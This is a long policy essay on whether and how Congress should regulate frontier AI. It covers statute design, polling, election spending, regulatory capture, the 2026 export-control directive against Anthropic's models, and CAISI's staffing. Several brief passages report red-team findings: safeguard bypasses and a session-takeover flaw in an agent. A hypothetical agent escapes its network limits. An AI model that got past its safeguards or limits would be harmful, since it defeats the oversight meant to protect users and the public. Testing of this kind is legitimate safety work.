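Delegating to an agency works only if the agency is competent and the courts accept how much power Congress has handed over. Delegation also tempts Congress to avoid deciding how much danger the public should accept, which is the decision elected members have the best claim to make. A law that tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risk leaves that decision to an official.

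### Numbers that can move

Some details have to be in the statute, because companies need to know whether it applies to them. Congress wrote a computing-power threshold into law in 1997, when it required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2 billion operations a second to about fifty countries. By late 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop computer that the government controlled as a weapon. The president could raise the threshold but had to tell Congress and then wait 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

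The export law went out of date in about two years, consistent with the pace argument, and the power to adjust it kept the damage small. But its threshold only had to be raised, while a frontier threshold may also have to be lowered. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as many. A regulator that could only raise the threshold, as under the FRONTIER Act, could not adjust it to cover the new model.

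Congress can also order regular reviews. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency often misses the deadline. It did not revise its 1997 ozone standard until 2008, after health groups had sued for a deadline. A review requirement is therefore most useful when somebody outside the agency can sue to enforce it. A five-year interval would also be far too long for frontier AI.

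### Laws that expire

An expiry date forces Congress to revisit a law, and the law's wording determines what happens if Congress doesn't act. In 2023, a program that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks was about to expire. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Paul objected when senators sought unanimous consent. The program lapsed, and inspectors lost the power to enforce its rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI testing program, which would end after seven years, could lapse in the same way.

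The FRONTIER Act's limits on state AI laws would last three years, Roll Call reports. If Congress did nothing then, the states would regain their powers. This expiry date would put pressure on people who want a single national rule to negotiate again. If Congress gave the testing program no end date but let the limits on states expire, a deadlock would leave more oversight in place.

Congress would also have to get every amendment to a permanent law through the Senate. The most dependable way to do that is to attach the amendment to the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than sixty years. Members could use the act to update a frontier AI law in small steps. But the act runs to thousands of pages, and an AI amendment may get little debate.

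### The case for a slow Congress

Some people think Congress is slow for good reason. The framers gave the House and Senate different terms and constituencies partly so that Congress would not immediately pass a law in response to a sudden alarm. Frontier AI bills would let officials shut down a company's main product, and officials could misuse that power against a company they disliked.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows the risk of legislating in haste. The government later relied on the act's section on business records to collect data on most Americans' telephone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the text did not allow this. Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later, when the section was due to expire. If the section had not been due to expire, opponents would have had to get a repeal past all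 the obstacles that stop other bills.

However, others still exercise power over frontier AI while Congress delays. While the frontier bills were pending, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its training runs. People who worry about hasty use of power should worry more about officials who improvise than about a statute with written reasons and hearings.

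Delay also makes it more likely that Congress will act after a disaster. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the election. Congress moves faster after a shock. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. But some AI disasters could kill many people, and a later law would not undo that harm.

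The 1962 drug law suggests that Congress can legislate both carefully and quickly if it starts work early. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it within months. Hearings and detailed drafts in the next Congress would similarly give lawmakers a bill to work from if a crisis came, even if no frontier AI bill passed at first.

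### Which of the five tasks need Congress

Only Congress can set a binding national standard for how much danger from frontier models is acceptable. Developers, agencies and states cannot impose one on their own.

The other tasks need Congress at the start. It would have to fund an overseer and give it the authority to access a developer's systems, halt a model and seek penalties large enough to matter. Other bodies can then do the daily work.

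Committees can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, which would have been a good way to follow up Anthropic's letter. They can also have GAO check whether a regulator is doing its job. But a few hearings a year cannot replace regular reports and inspections, and Congress has no reason to build its own testing laboratory.

Congress is badly suited to deciding whether a particular model may go ahead. A model could be on the market, and have a successor, before both chambers voted on it. Congress can prohibit a whole class of systems in advance, as Sanders and Casar propose, but somebody else would still have to judge whether a given model belonged to that class. Congress can set the penalties for breaking a law, but it cannot itself impose them on a company, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are statutes that punish a named party without a trial.

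## What moves Congress: voters, lobbying and regulatory capture

The usual argument for letting Congress set the national standard for frontier models is that voters can remove members who ignore them. This works only if voters have a view on oversight, they vote based on that view, and members fear them more than they fear the industry's money. Polls in 2026 showed that most voters had a view, but the evidence for the other two conditions is weaker.

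### What voters told pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

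Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63%, with another 16% unsure. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the concern predates the year's hacking incidents.

Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting a particular body to oversee it. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to oversee AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. These results are compatible, because someone can prefer an agency to no regulator and still trust outside experts more. A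 law that had an agency license outside experts would come close to satisfying both groups.

Voters have little faith in the politicians who would write such a law. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% Republicans, and 39% neither party. A January Fox News poll found that most voters thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

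### Why wide concern may not decide votes

Polls about AI show what people think once someone has raised the subject. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that when Americans were asked in September to name priorities for the president and Congress, only 16% included AI, up from 7% in December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. People could name several issues, so even fewer considered AI their main concern.

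If 64% of the 300,000 voters in a House district think AI is developing too fast, that is 192,000 people. If 16% of those also call AI a priority, about 31,000 remain. If one in ten of them would abandon their usual party over it, that makes about 3,100 voters, or 1% of the total. Each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by two points. This could decide a close race, but most House seats are not close. The voters would also need to see a difference between the candidates, which is hard when so many people trust neither party on AI.

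Political scientists disagree about how much Congress responds to public opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with whether the changes were adopted. After they accounted for what rich people and organized interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Critics replied that rich and middle-class Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often on the others. The public may be more likely to get what it wants on frontier oversight than on most issues, because part of the industry also wants binding rules.

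Elections can also give members a reason to wait. Semafor reported that in June many Democrats preferred to delay AI legislation until after November, when they might get more of the credit for it.

### What the November elections showed

Democrats won control of Congress, and opposition to AI data centers helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In the South Carolina race, Democrat Annie Andrews beat an industry-backed Republican whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

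This vote reflected concern about the economy more than support for frontier oversight. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that, of about 80,000 voters surveyed by the Associated Press, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. CBS News (2026), citing exit polls, also credited economic issues for the Democratic victory. The anger at data centers was largely about money too. The most common worry in Boudreau's poll was that they would raise utility bills. Members can respond to that worry with a bill on electricity prices, as the House did in September, without regulating frontier models.

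The clearest contest over frontier rules was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One group of AI donors backed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and another opposed him. He finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected regulation.

### Money on both sides

Most AI election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Two networks dominated AI super PAC spending, which Stan puts at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

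| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Money it said it had raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
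| Spending on the Bores race | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The fundraising totals come from an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives Amodei's donation and a slightly lower combined figure for the Bores race, $21.3 million. That was about two-fifths of the networks' primary spending.

The industry paid for both sides of the debate. By late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's related nonprofit in February. According to Sledge, Anthropic has barred the group from using its donations on elections. The restriction has a limited effect because a nonprofit that receives money for advocacy can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

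Most of the candidates these networks supported in close general elections lost. But most Republicans the networks backed were running in a bad year for their party, so the defeats are weak evidence about AI. For example, White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost in November. Cryptocurrency companies provided about two-thirds of the $250 million in White's title.

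Super PACs that lose close races may still benefit from their spending, because donors can earn the winner's goodwill in safe seats even though they cannot change the result there. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, spent this way on a larger scale. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and it could still advertise a success rate of about 92%.

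Fairshake also tried to make members afraid of it. In 2024 it took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and the next year Congress passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks members now have much less reason to fear such groups.

Fear is hard to measure from spending records, because Leading the Future need not spend anything against any member of Congress who keeps quiet about AI to avoid becoming its next target. The super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In July, Public First instead offered a reward, announcing $15 million to back a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of AI security, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

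### Lobbyists, aides and a trip to Austin

Companies spend far less on lobbying than on elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. But lobbyists talk to the people who write the bills. On June 3, the day after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Altman took OpenAI's blueprint to the Capitol. Semafor reports that he met the House Speaker, the Democratic leaders of both chambers and Bernie Sanders, among others.

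Aides matter as much as members, because they know the text of bills better and often decide whose advice the member hears. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days in late May. The aides toured facilities and had dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two Democrats who help lead their party's work on AI.

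Days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, which would have stopped states from making new AI rules for three years. The trade association had lobbied for such a limit and praised the draft. However, the draft was 269 pages long, so most of it must have been written before the trip. It also included audits that other parts of the industry opposed. The trip is therefore better evidence that the industry had access to the aides than that it wrote the draft.

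Access still has an effect if one side has much more of it. An aide who has spent three days hearing how a rule would slow down engineers will remember that when someone proposes the rule. Congress has few technical staff who could tell the aide whether the claim is true.

### Three forms of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that officials design and operate it "primarily for its benefit". This happens, he argued, because a few firms receive the gains from a favorable rule while many people share the cost. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five companies and costs each of 250 million adults $4. Each company gains $200 million and can afford lobbyists, while hardly anyone will study a bill to save $4.

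Capture can work in at least three ways:

- Companies buy favor, through campaign money or the prospect of a well-paid job.
- They shape what officials know, by supplying most of the expertise, data and company that officials rely on.
- They support rules that they can afford and their rivals cannot. Stigler thought that established firms would often want the government to keep newcomers out.

Campaign records provide some evidence about the first method but almost none about the second. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues, some of them affiliated with the research organization RAND, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten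 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

These counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works, and 17 people are a small sample. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so experts interviewed today might put more weight on campaign money. The study's most useful finding is that the experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others. A company can therefore capture policy by preventing a law as well as by writing one. The September accord, which lets six large companies decide what good controls are, could serve the industry in this way.

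### Sacks's case against Amodei's plan

David Sacks had the third method in mind when he called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His argument has four steps:

1. Assessments, audits and evaluators cost about the same whatever a company's size.
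2. A large developer can spread the cost over one widely sold family of models. A company with many small models cannot.
3. The rules would apply to the smaller companies too.
4. The large developers would therefore gain an advantage, which is why they want the rules.

The arithmetic behind the first two steps is sound. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. If compliance costs $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its annual revenue at that rate, while a startup with annual revenue of $40 million would pay half of its revenue.

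The third step is the weakest. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan would cover frontier AI companies. Anthropic's June framework exempts developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, so the startup would pay nothing. The FRONTIER Act also puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Sacks would have a point if a law treated a business that adapted someone else's frontier model as that model's developer. Congress can avoid this by defining "developer" carefully.

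However, exempting small firms may leave some dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and modify. Supporters of the plan cannot tell startups that the law will never affect them and also promise the public that it will cover every dangerous model. If cheap models became dangerous enough, the threshold would have to come down, and the problem of fixed costs would return. Congress could then pay for small developers' assessments or have a government laboratory do them.

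A threshold also does little to help a company just above it. A new developer with $1.1 billion of research spending and no sales would face the same rules as Anthropic, which can easily afford to comply. An established firm would gain most from keeping out developers of that size, since they might become serious competitors.

### Rules that bind their proposers

Another reply to Sacks is that the plan would hurt Anthropic more than most companies. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait matters little to a company whose models cannot help build their successors, but it could be a serious setback for Anthropic, which expects AI to do more and more of that work. Amodei has also accepted some delay without a law. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks.

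Embedded evaluators are a less convincing example. Anthropic has started working with them, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs, while a rival would have to start from nothing. The wait could also protect whoever is ahead, because it delays every developer equally.

Groups with different motives have often supported the same regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. Anthropic may have both moral and commercial motives. Sacks, a venture capitalist, comes from an industry that profits when startups face few rules. The plan may be good or bad regardless of either side's motives.

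### How to tell capture from sincere support

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture than Sacks does. A critic has to establish what the public interest requires, then show that policy has moved away from it and that the industry intended and caused the change. Showing that a rule favors large firms is not enough. Aviation safety rules also favor them by making it expensive to start an airline, but few passengers would want to abolish those rules.

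Anthropic's response to amendments would be some of the best evidence of whether it mainly wants safety or protection from competitors. Congress could offer the company a version of its plan with the same safeguards but less advantage over challengers, for example by paying for the assessments of companies with little revenue. If Anthropic mainly wanted safety, it should accept rather than find reasons to object.

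The timing of Amodei's first essay on pacing also bears on its sincerity. He published it in September, when OpenAI's Astra was gaining customers and Anthropic's growth was slowing. A company that is falling behind benefits when everyone has to slow down. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it regained a clear lead and still asked for limits on how fast it could use that lead.

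Consumer groups have also asked for binding safety standards, and most of the public wants more regulation. Neither has a product to sell, so their support makes it less likely that the rules serve only Anthropic, though it does not reveal Anthropic's motives. After a law passed, GAO could check its effects by comparing what developers of different sizes spent on compliance and counting how many new developers entered the field.

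Companies' private requests to Congress are the hardest evidence to get. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but the company does not have to disclose which side it took or what wording it proposed. If Congress published the changes companies requested to frontier bills, outsiders could compare them with the companies' essays.

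## Whether a regulator can do what Congress hands it

Most of the frontier bills would leave the daily work of oversight to the executive branch. This is called delegation, in which Congress gives an agency power, by statute, to make or apply rules. Courts limit what Congress can delegate, and an agency with ample legal power can still lack the people, information or independence to use it. The Under Secretary and the stop power in the FRONTIER Act are untested. But there is some evidence of how the Commerce Department would perform, because it already runs a small testing center and used an older law in June 2026 to take two models off the market.

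### How much power Congress can give away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from delegating it. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed broad grants of authority if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. It has struck down laws for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. In 2001 it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy whose cost an agency largely determines.

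A frontier law would probably pass this test. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. Three justices dissented in 2025, and some of them have long wanted a stricter rule under which Congress makes the policy choices and agencies only fill in details. Under that rule, the bill would be vulnerable because it lets officials and private verifiers decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Setting a maximum probability in the statute would reduce the legal risk and make elected members accountable for the number.

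The major questions doctrine is a more immediate obstacle. Under it, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before deciding something of vast economic or political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old section of the Clean Air Act to move the country away from coal power. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. An agency that used an older statute to create a permanent licensing system for AI would face a similar challenge. A new law that explicitly gave the agency this power would avoid most of that challenge.

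### Who decides what the law means

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a law that let fisheries regulators put observers on fishing boats. The regulators made herring boats pay for the observers, which the law did not clearly allow. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies could lead to the same dispute if it didn't say who pays.

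Undefined technical terms, such as "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule, are the main danger for an AI regulator. Suppose the regulator applied that term to an agent that got past its network limits for an hour, and the government sued a company for not reporting it. Before 2024, a judge would have asked whether the regulator's reading was reasonable. Today the judge would look for the best reading, and the company's lawyers could argue for a narrower one.

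Congress can avoid much of this by explicitly giving the agency power to define the term. *Loper Bright* allows that, and a judge would then mainly check that the agency stayed within that power and gave sensible reasons. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of server. The ruling makes a frontier law harder to draft but does little to weaken expert testing.

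### Who can fire the regulator

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal so that they could make decisions the president disliked. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not do this for the Federal Trade Commission, as reported in Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. The ruling probably covers other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding rules or decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A frontier AI regulator would need at least one of those powers, so the president could fire its head for blocking a model from a company the president favored.

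Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. This is a serious argument, since voters can't remove a commissioner. But they judge a president on everything at once, and the handling of one AI model will rarely decide an election.

The ruling leaves some room for independence. Roberts named the courts and the Federal Reserve as offices that do not necessarily hold executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but "may not foist those agencies upon the President" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Congress could probably set up an independent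 testing laboratory modeled on GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. The laboratory would have to rely on publishing its findings. It could not order a company to stop, because the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can remove. Any American body that can stop a model will therefore answer to the president.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

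In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress oversees agencies. In a "police patrol", members look for problems by holding hearings, reading reports or ordering audits. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer alarms, because members on patrol spend most of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, while an alarm directs them to a problem that some voter cares about and will thank them for fixing.

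Congress can rely on complaints to oversee an agency only if someone can see the problem and has a reason to report it. A developer that thinks an agency has treated it harshly will complain within hours, as Anthropic did in June. If the agency lets a dangerous model through, the developer has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never learn what the testers saw. If Congress relied on complaints alone, it would hear far more about too much regulation than about too little.

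Publishing test results would partly correct this, because independent researchers could then object to a lax decision. In early June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing evaluations. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the National Security Agency's part in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In November, CAISI was still not publishing its research.

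Congress would have to rely more on routine checks of the regulator's work. A statute could require the regulator to show its full test results to committee staff with security clearances every quarter, and the Government Accountability Office could check a sample. This would require technical staff, and Congress has few of them.

### The June order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order cut this to 30 days. A source told Axios that David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Axios (2026)).

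The order published in the Federal Register assigns the design of the review to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and the order does not name CAISI. The order also leaves it to developers to start the process, which they may do by asking the government whether a model they are building counts as a covered frontier model.

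The order's clause against mandatory licensing applied only to the order's own section on frontier models. It did not promise that companies could release a model without permission, though many readers took it that way. Another clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including a broad one held by Commerce.

### Eighteen days under export controls

On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a license before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

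The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. As the company understood it, this involved asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should be done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

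The Commerce Department did not publish the directive or its reasons for issuing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends companies private notices of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, usually about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one was broader than any before it. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual type of lawsuit, in which a judge can overturn an agency's action as arbitrary, so Anthropic had little hope of a quick ruling.

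Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce twelve questions. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, signed the letter with Obernolte, Franklin and Lieu. In the letter, released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they cited a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence and asked what facts showed such a risk. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. Although the four had written or sponsored much of the House's frontier AI legislation, they still had to ask "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored".

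It was not obvious from outside who in the government was responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but he was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Commerce restored access to Mythos for a group of trusted partners on June 26. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). If that is accurate, the government's own specialists did not share the alarm that led to the directive.

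The directive did work within hours, and a real emergency would call for that speed. Officials may also have known something they could not reveal. But an export control restricts access by nationality, while the concern was about a safeguard. An American criminal could have used the same trick without breaking the license rule. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American, so a company with better identity checks could have kept selling to them.

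### The undisclosed framework

Five Democratic senators complained on August 3 about the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they put nine questions to six officials, asking about the standards the administration used, the legal authority behind them, the agencies responsible and a company's right of appeal. The senators conceded that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but they objected to the process and said a predictable one "requires a statutory framework".

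They also argued that sudden restrictions push customers toward Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought this was only partly right. He told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that price and the freedom to modify a model mattered more, but he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse.

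On the day of the letter, the administration announced that it had finished the framework for voluntary reviews, but it did not release the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It was also unclear which companies knew the rules. Gioino writes that Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had edited a draft in late July, while people familiar with the plans said that AI firms including those three had yet to see the details on the morning of the August 4 briefing (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both reports could be true if the text changed after the companies edited it.

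It is sensible for the government to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what worried American officials. But an enemy would learn almost nothing from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to appeal, and a startup that wasn't invited to the briefing needs that information.

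More officials joined in October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance had just praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

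### CAISI's people, money and access

CAISI is the nearest thing the United States has to a frontier regulator's technical staff. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the government on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The center receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the center "tiny" but doesn't give a headcount. If salary, benefits and overhead come to $250,000 a person, that budget would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing power.

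CAISI has had difficulty keeping a director. The administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but replaced him with Chris Fall within days. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads the standards institute, became acting director as well (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. According to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings will be softened for political reasons, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center money.

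The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects of CAISI's tests. Because the testing agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could decline to renew.

CAISI's work seems to be good. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, used together, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI has also published critical evaluations of DeepSeek's Chinese models. It is hard to establish how much more it has done. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an article on the anonymous website The Standing, reports more than forty evaluations by June, but the site is a weak source. Partners add some capacity. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry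 risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Members of both parties want to enlarge the center. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June to put it into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the center needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. Even City Journal, the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, argued that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity (*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026)).

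### An illustration: how many evaluators?

The following numbers are invented, to show how a staffing need arises. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models or major updates a year, and the government needs 30 staff-weeks to test each. That makes 900 staff-weeks. An evaluator who works 45 weeks a year supplies 45 of them, so the agency needs

900 ÷ 45 = 20 full-time evaluators.

A regulator with only 12 staff has 540 staff-weeks and can test 18 of the 30 models. If the law lets a developer proceed when the deadline passes, as OpenAI's blueprint would, the other 12 models reach the public untested.

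Twenty evaluators at $250,000 each would cost $5 million, which seems affordable at half of CAISI's budget. But 30 staff-weeks per model may be far too few. Anthropic says that government testers, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before release. If they spent 3,000 hours, that is 75 staff-weeks on the safeguards alone, and the agency would need 50 evaluators to spend that long on each model. AI agents could do some of the testing and reduce that number, though someone would have to check their work.

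The agency would also need lawyers, rule writers, and people to read incident reports on weekends. Recruiting staff may be harder than funding their positions. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could lift the cap for this office, as the June discussion draft would have done.

### Britain tests, Europe can fine

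Britain's AI Security Institute has the capacity that CAISI lacks. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times as large, at some $80 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff by late 2025 and had tested over 30 advanced models in two years. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. They also measured progress in safeguards. Finding a general way around the biological safeguards took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

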